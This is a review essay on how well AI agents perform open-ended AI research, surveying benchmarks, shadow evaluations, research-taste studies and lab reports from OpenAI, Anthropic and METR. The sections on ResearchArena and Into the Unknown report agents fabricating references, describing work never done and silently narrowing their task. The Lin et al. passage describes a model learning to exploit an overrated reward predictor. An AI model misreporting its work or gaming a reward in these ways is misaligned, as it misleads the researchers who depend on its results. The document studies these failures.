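Open-ended research requires researchers to work out the method, the evidence they need and the standard of success for themselves. The agents in the speedrun experiments didn't have to do this, because they were searching over training recipes with a score already supplied. Their records are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent could take a research question and produce a sound, original paper.

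### Why scores and peer review leave the question open

Most tests of AI research ability use verifiable tasks, which a program can score against a fixed measure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that these tasks leave out much of the work of research. Before an agent can raise a score step by step, it has to choose good hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, and recognize when an approach has failed and it should start again.

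Some developers have instead sent AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers judge them without knowing who wrote them. This tests the whole research project, but reviewers' decisions are inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the one that gets in.

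### The AI Scientist

The best-known attempt at passing peer review was more open-ended than that. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes a system called The AI Scientist. After a person names a subfield of machine learning, the system proposes research directions, each with an experimental plan, and searches the literature to discard ideas that resemble existing work. It then writes code and runs experiments. The version that starts without human-written code tries several variants of a program and develops the best one through four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations. The system then uses its notes and plots to write the paper in a blank conference template, and an automated reviewer grades it.

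In 2025, Lu and colleagues submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading AI conference. They had picked the most promising outputs at each stage by hand, checking that the idea suited the workshop and that the code ran and did what the paper described, but they didn't edit the papers. The organizers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, while the other two scored too low. The team withdrew the high-scoring paper as planned.

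The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. One acceptance in three is weak evidence of workshop-level quality, because if each paper had only a 30% chance, at least one would still get in about two-thirds of the time. The accepted paper also reported a negative result, which was the workshop's theme. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

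They also found that newer language models produced papers with higher scores from their automated reviewer. The reviewer's decisions on 2025 conference papers were about as accurate overall as human ones, but it accepted 52% of the papers the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. Given this leniency, the higher scores may partly reflect better presentation.

### Checking papers against their files

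In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what such reviewers miss. Using their system, ResearchArena, they gave three commercial agents a topic in computer science, short written guidelines and a computer, and let them choose an idea, run experiments and write a paper. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 topics, producing 117 papers in total at about $9 apiece.

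An automated reviewer that read only the papers gave Claude Code's an average score of 5.45 out of 10. On the same scale, human-written papers averaged 5.34 if ICLR had rejected them and 5.59 if it had accepted them. Zhang and colleagues then had AI reviewers examine the code and logs as well, and inspected every paper themselves.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
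|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that contradict their own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fabricated references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that depart from the experimental plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

The two kinds of review used different reviewers and guidelines, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop in scores. The contradictions are harder to dispute, because reviewers can check a paper's numbers against the saved output. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers would get into a leading conference. More computing power didn't help Codex, whose average score fell slightly when it repeated the machine learning topics on eight much faster chips.

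These findings concern execution and honesty. Zhang and colleagues left novelty out of their own inspection because they considered it too subjective, so ResearchArena is mainly evidence that agents failed before originality became an issue.

### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked researchers who had written the paper to grade the result as if reviewing for NeurIPS. The agent couldn't look up the answer because nobody had published it, and the graders could assess the agent's answer in detail because they had already spent months on the problem.

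They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, on "personas", is about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that researchers can measure and adjust by changing the model's parameters. The second is about TabPFN and similar models, which predict missing entries in a table from labeled example rows. These models become less accurate, without warning, when new data stop resembling the examples. The task was to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed harmlessly.

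The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold (software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it working). For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model credits, additional credits for renting chips, and full internet access. It could start more copies of itself and send drafts to several AI reviewers. Humans helped only by fixing a bug in the scaffold, extending the original five-day deadline by a day, and asking for a more readable rewrite.

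| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering almost entirely alone, debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question on this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders praised the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. In the personas project, the agent found that training a model on the style of harmful answers, without the harmful content, didn't make it misbehave more broadly. The grader thought this result was new and significant.

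### Five ways the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five recurring failures, two of which have little to do with ideas. First, the agents drifted from their instructions. For instance, both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which would have disqualified them before review. Second, the agents managed their resources badly. The personas agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours, and it finished with almost two-thirds of its model credits unspent.

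A third failure was that the agents didn't backtrack from dead ends. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of starting over, it decided to write a paper arguing that the models' internal workings gave no advantage in detecting harmful changes. This is mainly a failure of persistence, since a researcher can drop a failing approach and go back to exploring before having a better idea.

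The agents also misjudged what a publishable paper requires, which is a matter of research taste. To measure whether training had made a model more formal or cheerful, the personas agent counted words from a list associated with each trait. But it had trained the model on text full of such words, so the score could rise without any deeper change in personality. In the TabPFN project, the agent inferred a general impossibility from a few failed signals, which the grader Viet Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy.

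The remaining failure is the most relevant to originality. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their designs were weak, and copies of the agents acting as reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but uninteresting, whereas a researcher might have reframed the question or devised a stronger test. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, said that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

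Even this failure is only partly about originality. Some of the study's coauthors thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought they had fixed on an early belief and couldn't reason their way out of it. Originality was also the personas paper's highest-scoring category and tied for the highest in the TabPFN paper. A conference paper needs much less originality than the transformer did, and the agents fell short of that lower standard largely for other reasons. The shadow evaluations are therefore good evidence against full automation by these systems in mid-2026, but only indirect evidence that the systems fall short at original discovery.

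### A second model, and the limits of two papers

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the scaffold the model's developer built for it. Most of the failures recurred, though the resource problem was different. The agent tried one hypothesis after another, had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write, and spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. It improved on the first run by finding a real dataset that had changed over time, where the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

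The scaffold could still have contributed to the failures. The OpenClaw bug forced the agent to restart 14 times in one project and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. A reader commenting on the study's companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), argued that budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough may depend as much on the scaffold as on the model. If so, developers might be able to fix several of the five failures without a better model. After some pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, but it made sweeping changes based on a single example and didn't solve the main problems.

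Two papers are also a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had answered the same questions by other methods and may have preferred their own. In a comment not meant for the formal review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". The agents had no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which probably encouraged the negative-result papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, the graders' objections are specific, and the agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same ones.

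### Do newer models fail in the same way?

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue that when an agent fails at research, the failure is evidence only about that model at that time. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research workflows, Opus 4.8 scored 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Claude Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran swarms of the newer models for weeks on optimization theory and physical science, giving them a field or topic but no ideas. The agents produced more drafts and proofs than the two researchers could review. The researchers found no major error in the part they had checked, but they had not yet established how much of the work was new.

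Gusev and Bernal Neira also point to a system that did much better with the same model, Opus 4.8. *ScientistTwo* (2026) starts from accepted conference papers and tries to improve on them. It succeeded on 86 of 107 problems, and 72.1% of its papers satisfied an automated reviewer. In the ResearchArena study, the same reviewer would have accepted 52% of the human papers that ICLR rejected. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that human reviewers rated the system's papers about as highly as accepted ones, though the system's builders ran that evaluation. Its tasks also had measures that a program could score, so it shows how far a good scaffold can take a model when somebody has already defined success. On fixed problems, *TasteVal* likewise found better judgment than the shadow evaluations did.

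Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents the nearest substitute so far, a benchmark for which scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, each proposed an unpublished follow-up to one of their own papers and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each attempted all 15 problems with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed a check for honesty, most often because the agent described work it had never done or reported numbers that conflicted with its records.

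Honesty varied greatly between models. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, so favoring its own work may explain part of its lead. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which analyzed 800 attempts by eight combinations of model and scaffold, also found that rates of fabrication varied substantially, although the core failures were common to all eight.

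Lee and colleagues also saw agents fail to backtrack and reduce the scope of their task without saying so, much as Opus 4.8 had. Most of the problems came from physics, chemistry and materials science, and an agent had to satisfy every item on a long checklist, so the agents may have made considerable progress despite a total of zero. The scientists supplied the direction and told the agents every condition in advance. The failures are therefore better evidence of problems with persistence and reliable execution than of a lack of originality, and they suggest that the newest models still struggled with both persistence and execution.

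### Agents that choose their own questions

In all these experiments people supplied at least a topic, and usually much more. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave the agent only a broad area, societal problems that can be studied with public data, and let it choose the question. The paper reports every run. The agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, listed recent technologies, looked for fields where each might remove an obstacle, and wrote at least 12 candidate questions. It discarded those whose answers followed from definitions or could not be determined from public data, and scored the rest. A second model criticized the five best before the agent chose one.

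All five runs ended in a finished paper without any human advice on the research. A reviewing agent reran the work behind each first draft and reproduced the draft's numbers. Two other AI models then graded the final papers.

| Average score out of 5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Novelty | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Generality | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Interest of the research question | 3.2 | 3.4 |

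In 19 of 20 reviews, the grader thought the main answer was partly predictable from the study's design. The questions also resembled one another, although no run had access to the others. Four of the five papers used the same kind of satellite data, which summarizes each patch of land as a list of numbers. The agents responded to criticism much as those in the shadow evaluations had. One draft claimed satellite data helped match similar wetlands, but the agent's own control tests with scrambled data had produced effects just as large. The agent withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed this out.

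This is more direct evidence about originality, because the agents finished competent studies and still scored poorly on novelty. But it is weak evidence, because only AI models graded the papers and none of the five studies was about AI. The procedure also favored topics with plenty of public data, which partly explains why the runs converged.

Fujimura's 13 development runs came closer to AI research. When the instructions named computer science as the field, the agents mostly proposed studies of computer systems and AI tools. In one run, seven of 15 candidate questions concerned storage, compression, caching or removing duplicate data. Fujimura suspected that the agent was taking its topics from the limits on its own computer. After a new version of the instructions dropped the field and suggested societal problems, 14 of the next 15 candidates were about society. Other parts of the instructions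 changed too, but the agents seem to have judged what was worth studying largely from a sentence or two that a person had written.

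## Can AI judge which experiments and directions are worth pursuing?

Fujimura's agents relied heavily on their instructions to choose a question, but choosing a question is only one part of research taste. A researcher can be good at it and still be poor at designing experiments or interpreting results. Those skills are easier to test, because an experiment on a small model produces a result within hours or days, while the value of a research direction can remain unclear for years.

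Some tests avoid the wait for results by using past research. *TastyBench* ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they had gathered citations, then checked whether a model ranked their methods in a similar order. But someone who can recognize a good method after others have developed it might not have known beforehand that it was worth trying. Another test has models judge AI safety proposals before the work is done, but it compares their judgments with experts' opinions rather than with results.

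### Experimental taste on a fixed problem

*TasteVal*, from October 2026, compares judgments made in advance with what happened. A model that codes well can get good results from mediocre experiments, so *TasteVal* splits the work between two agents to measure experimental taste alone. The Researcher, the model under test, describes an experiment in words and can't write, run or read the code. The Coder, which is Claude Opus 4.8 in every attempt, carries out the description and reports the numbers without interpreting them. If the description leaves out an important choice, the Coder marks the experiment as failed and explains what was missing, so that the Coder doesn't make research decisions. The Researcher then draws conclusions from the report and describes the next experiment.

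The eight tasks are secret, but the paper includes the instructions for a similar, unused task. The Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and has to select 500 million to train a fixed small model. The score is the model's average prediction error, with every language counting equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, which means repeating the whole Zulu pool between four and five times. The Researcher then decides whether to spend the next few hours filtering out spam, changing the shares, or testing how much repetition is harmful.

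Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip, or after 120 hours in total. Experiments run one at a time. The developers recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do the tasks under the same limits and with the same Coder. The experts were paid to read about the subject beforehand, but they couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

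The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needs. If the expert reaches a score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes behind the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score. If the model took 40 hours to reach that score and the expert passed it after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. A multiplier of 2 is equivalent to having a chip that runs twice as fast, not to having two chips, because a second chip allows more experiments at once but no more rounds of learning from the results.

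The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing time as the best experts to get equally far. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The interval is wide because results differ greatly between tasks, and Opus 5.5 attempted only seven of them because it refused the eighth.

Between 2023 and December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months. Yet the models' final scores show no significant acceleration. They have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, on a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert's solution scores 1.

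| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the final score rose by 63% while the multiplier rose about eightfold. This can happen because progress on a fixed problem slows down, so a small gain in final score can correspond to a large saving in time. Suppose there is only one task, and the expert reaches a score of 0.7 after 11 hours and 1 after 40 hours. A model that ends at 0.7 gets a multiplier of 11/40, or about 0.28, and a model that ends at 1 gets a multiplier of 1. A third model might reach 1 after 17 hours, for a multiplier of 40/17, or about 2.4, and then improve only to 1.14 because further gains have become difficult for it too.

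A high multiplier helps a laboratory with too few chips find many modest improvements sooner. The final score is more relevant if the laboratory needs a result that its best people couldn't reach at all, and Opus 5.5 is only modestly ahead on that measure.

*TasteVal* also found weaknesses in how models interpret results. The strongest experts began by repeating a run to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The experts also usually made one change at a time, while Claude Fable 5.1 packed several training runs into one experiment and so seldom abandoned an idea halfway through.

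A high multiplier also doesn't require invention. Neither the experts nor the models submitted anything that counted as Invented. The graders classified 72% of the experts' submissions as combinations of published components, 20% as tuned versions of existing recipes and 8% as modifications. The models' lack of invention is therefore weak evidence that they are worse than experts at discovery.

### Proposals compared with the next year's papers

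*TasteVal* gives models a problem to work on, whereas Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own in *IdeaTaste*. The researchers collected the literature in four areas (machine learning systems, code generation, world models and automated research) up to the end of 2025. Agents based on six language models then searched this fixed collection and wrote over 90,000 research proposals. Zhong and colleagues compared the proposals with about 11,600 papers published in these areas between January and August 2026.

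Zhong and colleagues compared the proposals with the papers by citations and by ideas. For citations, they divided the number of references a proposal and a paper shared by the number of distinct references across both lists, then found the closest paper to each proposal and the closest proposal to each paper. For ideas, a language model summarized every document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judged whether two summaries agreed under each heading, and rarer kinds of agreement counted for more. To set a human baseline, they compared the 2026 papers with one another in the same way.

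The proposals reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. Even the human level on ideas is low, between 10.5 and 13.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, because researchers in the same area seldom do quite the same thing. Making a set of proposals up to 17 times larger barely helped.

The models' proposals matched the problems in 2026 papers more often than the approaches. In machine learning systems, one set of proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the problems of 1.8% of the 2026 papers and the approaches of 0.1%. By comparison, 28% of those papers shared a problem with another 2026 paper, and 4% shared an approach.

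One case concerned mixture-of-experts models, which lose time fetching the parameters they need for each token. A 2026 paper addressed this by retraining the part of the network that selects parameters, so that it would favor those it had used recently. One proposal from Qwen3.8-27B was to leave the network unchanged and predict which parameters it would need next, so that they could be fetched early. Another proposal from the same model matched the paper's approach.

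### Bad taste or different taste?

Predicting what to fetch isn't obviously a worse idea than retraining the network. The 2026 papers record what a community chose to do, which depends partly on fashion. They could also build on work that appeared after the end of 2025, which the agents couldn't read. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a low match doesn't by itself imply low quality, and their results confirm this. Llama 4 Scout matched the most ideas, but human reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, but its proposals were rated 46.9, close to the papers' average of 49.5.

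These ratings come from a blinded review in which 11 experienced reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026. Half the proposals were matched with a paper on a similar idea, half the papers were matched with a similar proposal, and the rest had no match. If the unmatched proposals were good directions that researchers had overlooked, reviewers should have rated them about as highly as the unmatched papers.

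| | Overall rating: AI proposals | Overall rating: papers | Expected success: AI proposals | Expected success: papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a counterpart | 39 | 50 | 54 | 69 |
| Without a counterpart | 38 | 49 | 47 | 72 |

The overall ratings barely depended on whether a document had a counterpart, but the gap in expected success between proposals and papers grew from 15 points for matched documents to 26 for unmatched ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are mostly weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

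That is probably right on average, but the size of the gap is doubtful. The reviewers were predicting success, and Si and colleagues had found that experts' scores for untested ideas poorly predict how those ideas turn out. The papers also had an advantage, because their authors could test their ideas and drop the failures before publishing. Finally, the blinding was imperfect. Reviewers labeled the proposals as AI-generated 86% of the time and the papers 39% of the time, so a dislike of machine-written text may have lowered some scores.

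An average is also a poor guide to rare successes. A community that overlooks a direction as good as the transformer loses a lot, even if the other unmatched proposals are worthless, but a sample of 48 would probably not include such a direction. Finding one would require carrying out many proposals.

### Why the two tests give different impressions

*TasteVal* suggests that models now have better experimental taste than experts, while *IdeaTaste* finds them far from matching human researchers. This is partly because *TasteVal* includes the strongest systems available in autumn 2026, whereas *IdeaTaste* mostly tests smaller or cheaper ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The scoring also differs, since *TasteVal* rewards results and *IdeaTaste* rewards agreement with people.

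The most important difference is probably feedback. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments in an average *TasteVal* attempt and could change direction after each one. The agents in *IdeaTaste* had 20 steps to search, read and write, and ran no experiments. Researchers often arrive at an approach by trying several and seeing what fails, so it makes sense that the proposals differed most from published work in their approaches.

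Experiments alone don't remove the difficulty if the Researcher has no reliable score. On four tasks, *TasteVal* withheld the scoring method and the validation data, so the models had to devise their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts kept their scores, which puts the models at a disadvantage. Still, the drops are consistent with the shadow evaluations. Opus 4.8 matched the best experts' final scores in *TasteVal*, but graders rejected both papers it wrote when given a research question and no score to improve.

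### Learning taste from results

If feedback matters this much, developers might be able to train research taste by rewarding models for proposing experiments that succeed. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* predicts that laboratories will do this by using reinforcement learning on the whole process, from idea to code, experiment and result. The main obstacle, according to the essay, is that informative results are sparse and arrive long after the idea.

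Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, calculated what it would cost to test every proposal directly. Their example has 100 training updates, each based on 32 research situations with 8 proposals apiece, or 25,600 proposals in total. Testing one proposal by training a 486-million-parameter model takes about 45 hours on an Nvidia B200 chip. Testing them all would take about 1.15 million chip-hours and cost over $16 million.

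Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to the architecture, training objective or optimizer of other language models. They replaced most real tests of its proposals with predictions. GPT-6 Sol used the records of 100 real experiments to estimate how much each new proposal would help, and this estimate was the reward. At three points during training, they ran some of the proposals with the highest estimates and added the real results to the records. The whole procedure used 200 real training runs.

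Before this training, its proposals usually made standard language models worse. Afterward, on tasks it hadn't trained on, its proposals reduced prediction error by an average of 0.017 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.0065 for proposals from GPT-6 Sol, the model that had supplied its rewards. The skill also carried over to a family of language models that Lin and colleagues had left out of training.

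The predictor needed fresh real results to stay accurate. When it had only its original 100 records, its accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than guessing, because training had led the student to make the proposals that the predictor overrated. In one case, the predictor rated a harmful change to an optimizer as helpful, and the share of relevant proposals containing that change rose from 30% to 79%. When the predictor was given fresh results, the first correction exposed the mistake and the share fell to 8%.

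This decline resembles a common account of human research taste, in which researchers build judgment by watching experiments and lose it as the field moves on. On that account, being clever can't replace a steady supply of new results. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, found good evidence that experience matters. They asked language models to rank untried changes to a small model by how much each would help, then measured the correlation between that ranking and the true order, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 no relation. One model scored 0.609 with little reasoning and 0.648 with the maximum amount. It scored 0.892 with little reasoning when it also had records of earlier experiments on the same system. Across 13 models, the weakest with records did better than the strongest without them.

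More reasoning had a larger effect in *TasteVal*, where the compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 rose from 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at the highest. There, the model gathered its own results as it worked, so it had new information to reason about.

Experience may be necessary, but a machine can acquire it quickly. It can read the records of hundreds of experiments at once, and a laboratory can give the same records to every copy. Some of the knowledge also transfers between systems. When Wang and colleagues supplied records only from other language models, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

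Predictions based on such records can also be wrong. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the optimizer Muon would improve Karpathy's nanochat, because Muon variants had mostly helped elsewhere. But nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. A language model that was given no records predicted almost exactly how much worse, presumably because it took the existing setup into account.

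Other researchers have trained models' judgment on different kinds of feedback. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) draws 502 questions from the records of long tasks, each about which direction would turn out better. A model that learned from a teacher's reasoning about the better choices improved on unfamiliar tasks, and its advice made agents more likely to complete their work. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pick the more cited of two papers from the same field and period, which raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. It did about as well on papers from the year after its training data ended. They then used it to reward another model for proposing follow-up ideas. This comes closer to judging directions, but citations measure popularity as well as quality, and judging the resulting proposals doesn't show whether the ideas would work.

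*Reinforcement Learning, Agency and Taste* argues that this sort of training has a limit. The essay accepts that feedback on research can be noisy, since people also learn from noisy and incomplete feedback, but holds that learners develop taste mainly through choices they make themselves. A child who picks a science project and sees it through learns what is worth trying next, while a child given a finished plan learns only to carry it out. Pretraining is like the second case, because the model predicts text that other people chose and can't influence what it reads next. On this view, the reinforcement learning that follows can sharpen a model's existing viewpoints but can't give it a radically new one. The essay's example of great taste is Einstein, who kept two successful theories that seemed to conflict and gave up universal time instead.

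The essay's argument rests largely on analogies with how people and animals learn, not on experiments with research taste. Lin and colleagues showed that reinforcement can train a model whose proposals mostly hurt performance to make useful ones, even for unfamiliar systems. But they trained it to suggest single changes to an existing recipe, with prediction error as the fixed measure of success. The model never had to choose a problem or deal with the results of that choice over a long project, so the essay's stronger claim about new viewpoints remains untested.

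Their method would be difficult to extend to choosing problems. They could correct the predictor because one training run shows whether a change helps. It may take years to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and a developer would need results from many directions, including ones that people had neglected. Later papers, like those in *IdeaTaste*, are easier to get than these results, but using them as a substitute would reward a model for choosing what researchers were going to choose anyway.

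## What has AI changed inside the leading laboratories?

The tests of taste and open-ended research covered so far mostly used problems created for testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published measurements of what happens when their own researchers use AI agents for everyday work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has analyzed the progress of both companies. These measurements cover real frontier research, but the companies choose what to release, and a laboratory's progress usually has several causes.

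### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Across the research organization, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, though this ratio measures running time rather than useful output.

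OpenAI sorted its agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI R&D into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analyzing results, and communicating them. Output in every category grew between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs have grown notably since. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' tokens. Token counts understate planning because a decision that shapes months of work may take one sentence, but OpenAI also says that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

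In November the company published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), which estimates how often agents complete research tasks without human help. The table shows the figures from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
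| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. Both are execution, so the gap reflects differences in difficulty among engineering tasks rather than a difference between engineering and ideas. Idea-heavy work appears mainly in the September breakdown, as planning, which agents hardly did.

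These rates depend on which tasks researchers chose to hand over, rather than on a fixed test. During the year they handed over longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. They may also have learned which tasks suit an agent, which would raise it. Agents still often needed help with longer tasks. In the six months before the September report, a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

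Agents have removed some everyday obstacles. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for colleagues whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though the company also had much more compute than in 2025.

### What it means for Claude to lead research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, compares Claude's progress to that of an employee gaining seniority. New employees carry out tasks others have specified. More experienced employees are given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and work out the method themselves. The most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at running well-specified experiments and can often find its own method,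 but lags far behind them in choosing goals.

Chan and colleagues reported that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's R&D work by August, up from 1% in March. "Leading" means that Claude needed only high-level human supervision. This seems closest to the middle of Anthropic's ladder, since the supervisor can still supply the goal. The rise therefore suggests that people have stopped specifying the method for about a quarter of the work, but not that Claude has started to pick the problems.

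It is less clear how much more research gets done. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

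These numbers differ partly because some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring research taste. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a direction that turned out to be a detour. Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the session's outcome, then compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's proposal better in 51% of cases and Claude Mythos Preview's better in 64%.

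But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, a model that won 64% of the time against bad choices and 20% against good ones would win about 42% of comparisons overall. Such a model could be useful as a second opinion but would probably do worse than the researcher if it made every decision.

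### METR's estimate for Anthropic

More code and more experiments are valuable to a laboratory mainly if its models improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models had done so. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The report's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

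METR estimates that Anthropic's models' scores on an index of well-specified tasks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR considers the index's connection to broader ability uncertain.

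METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

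If the attribution is right, AI must have much more than doubled the researchers' effective labor. Ajeya Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

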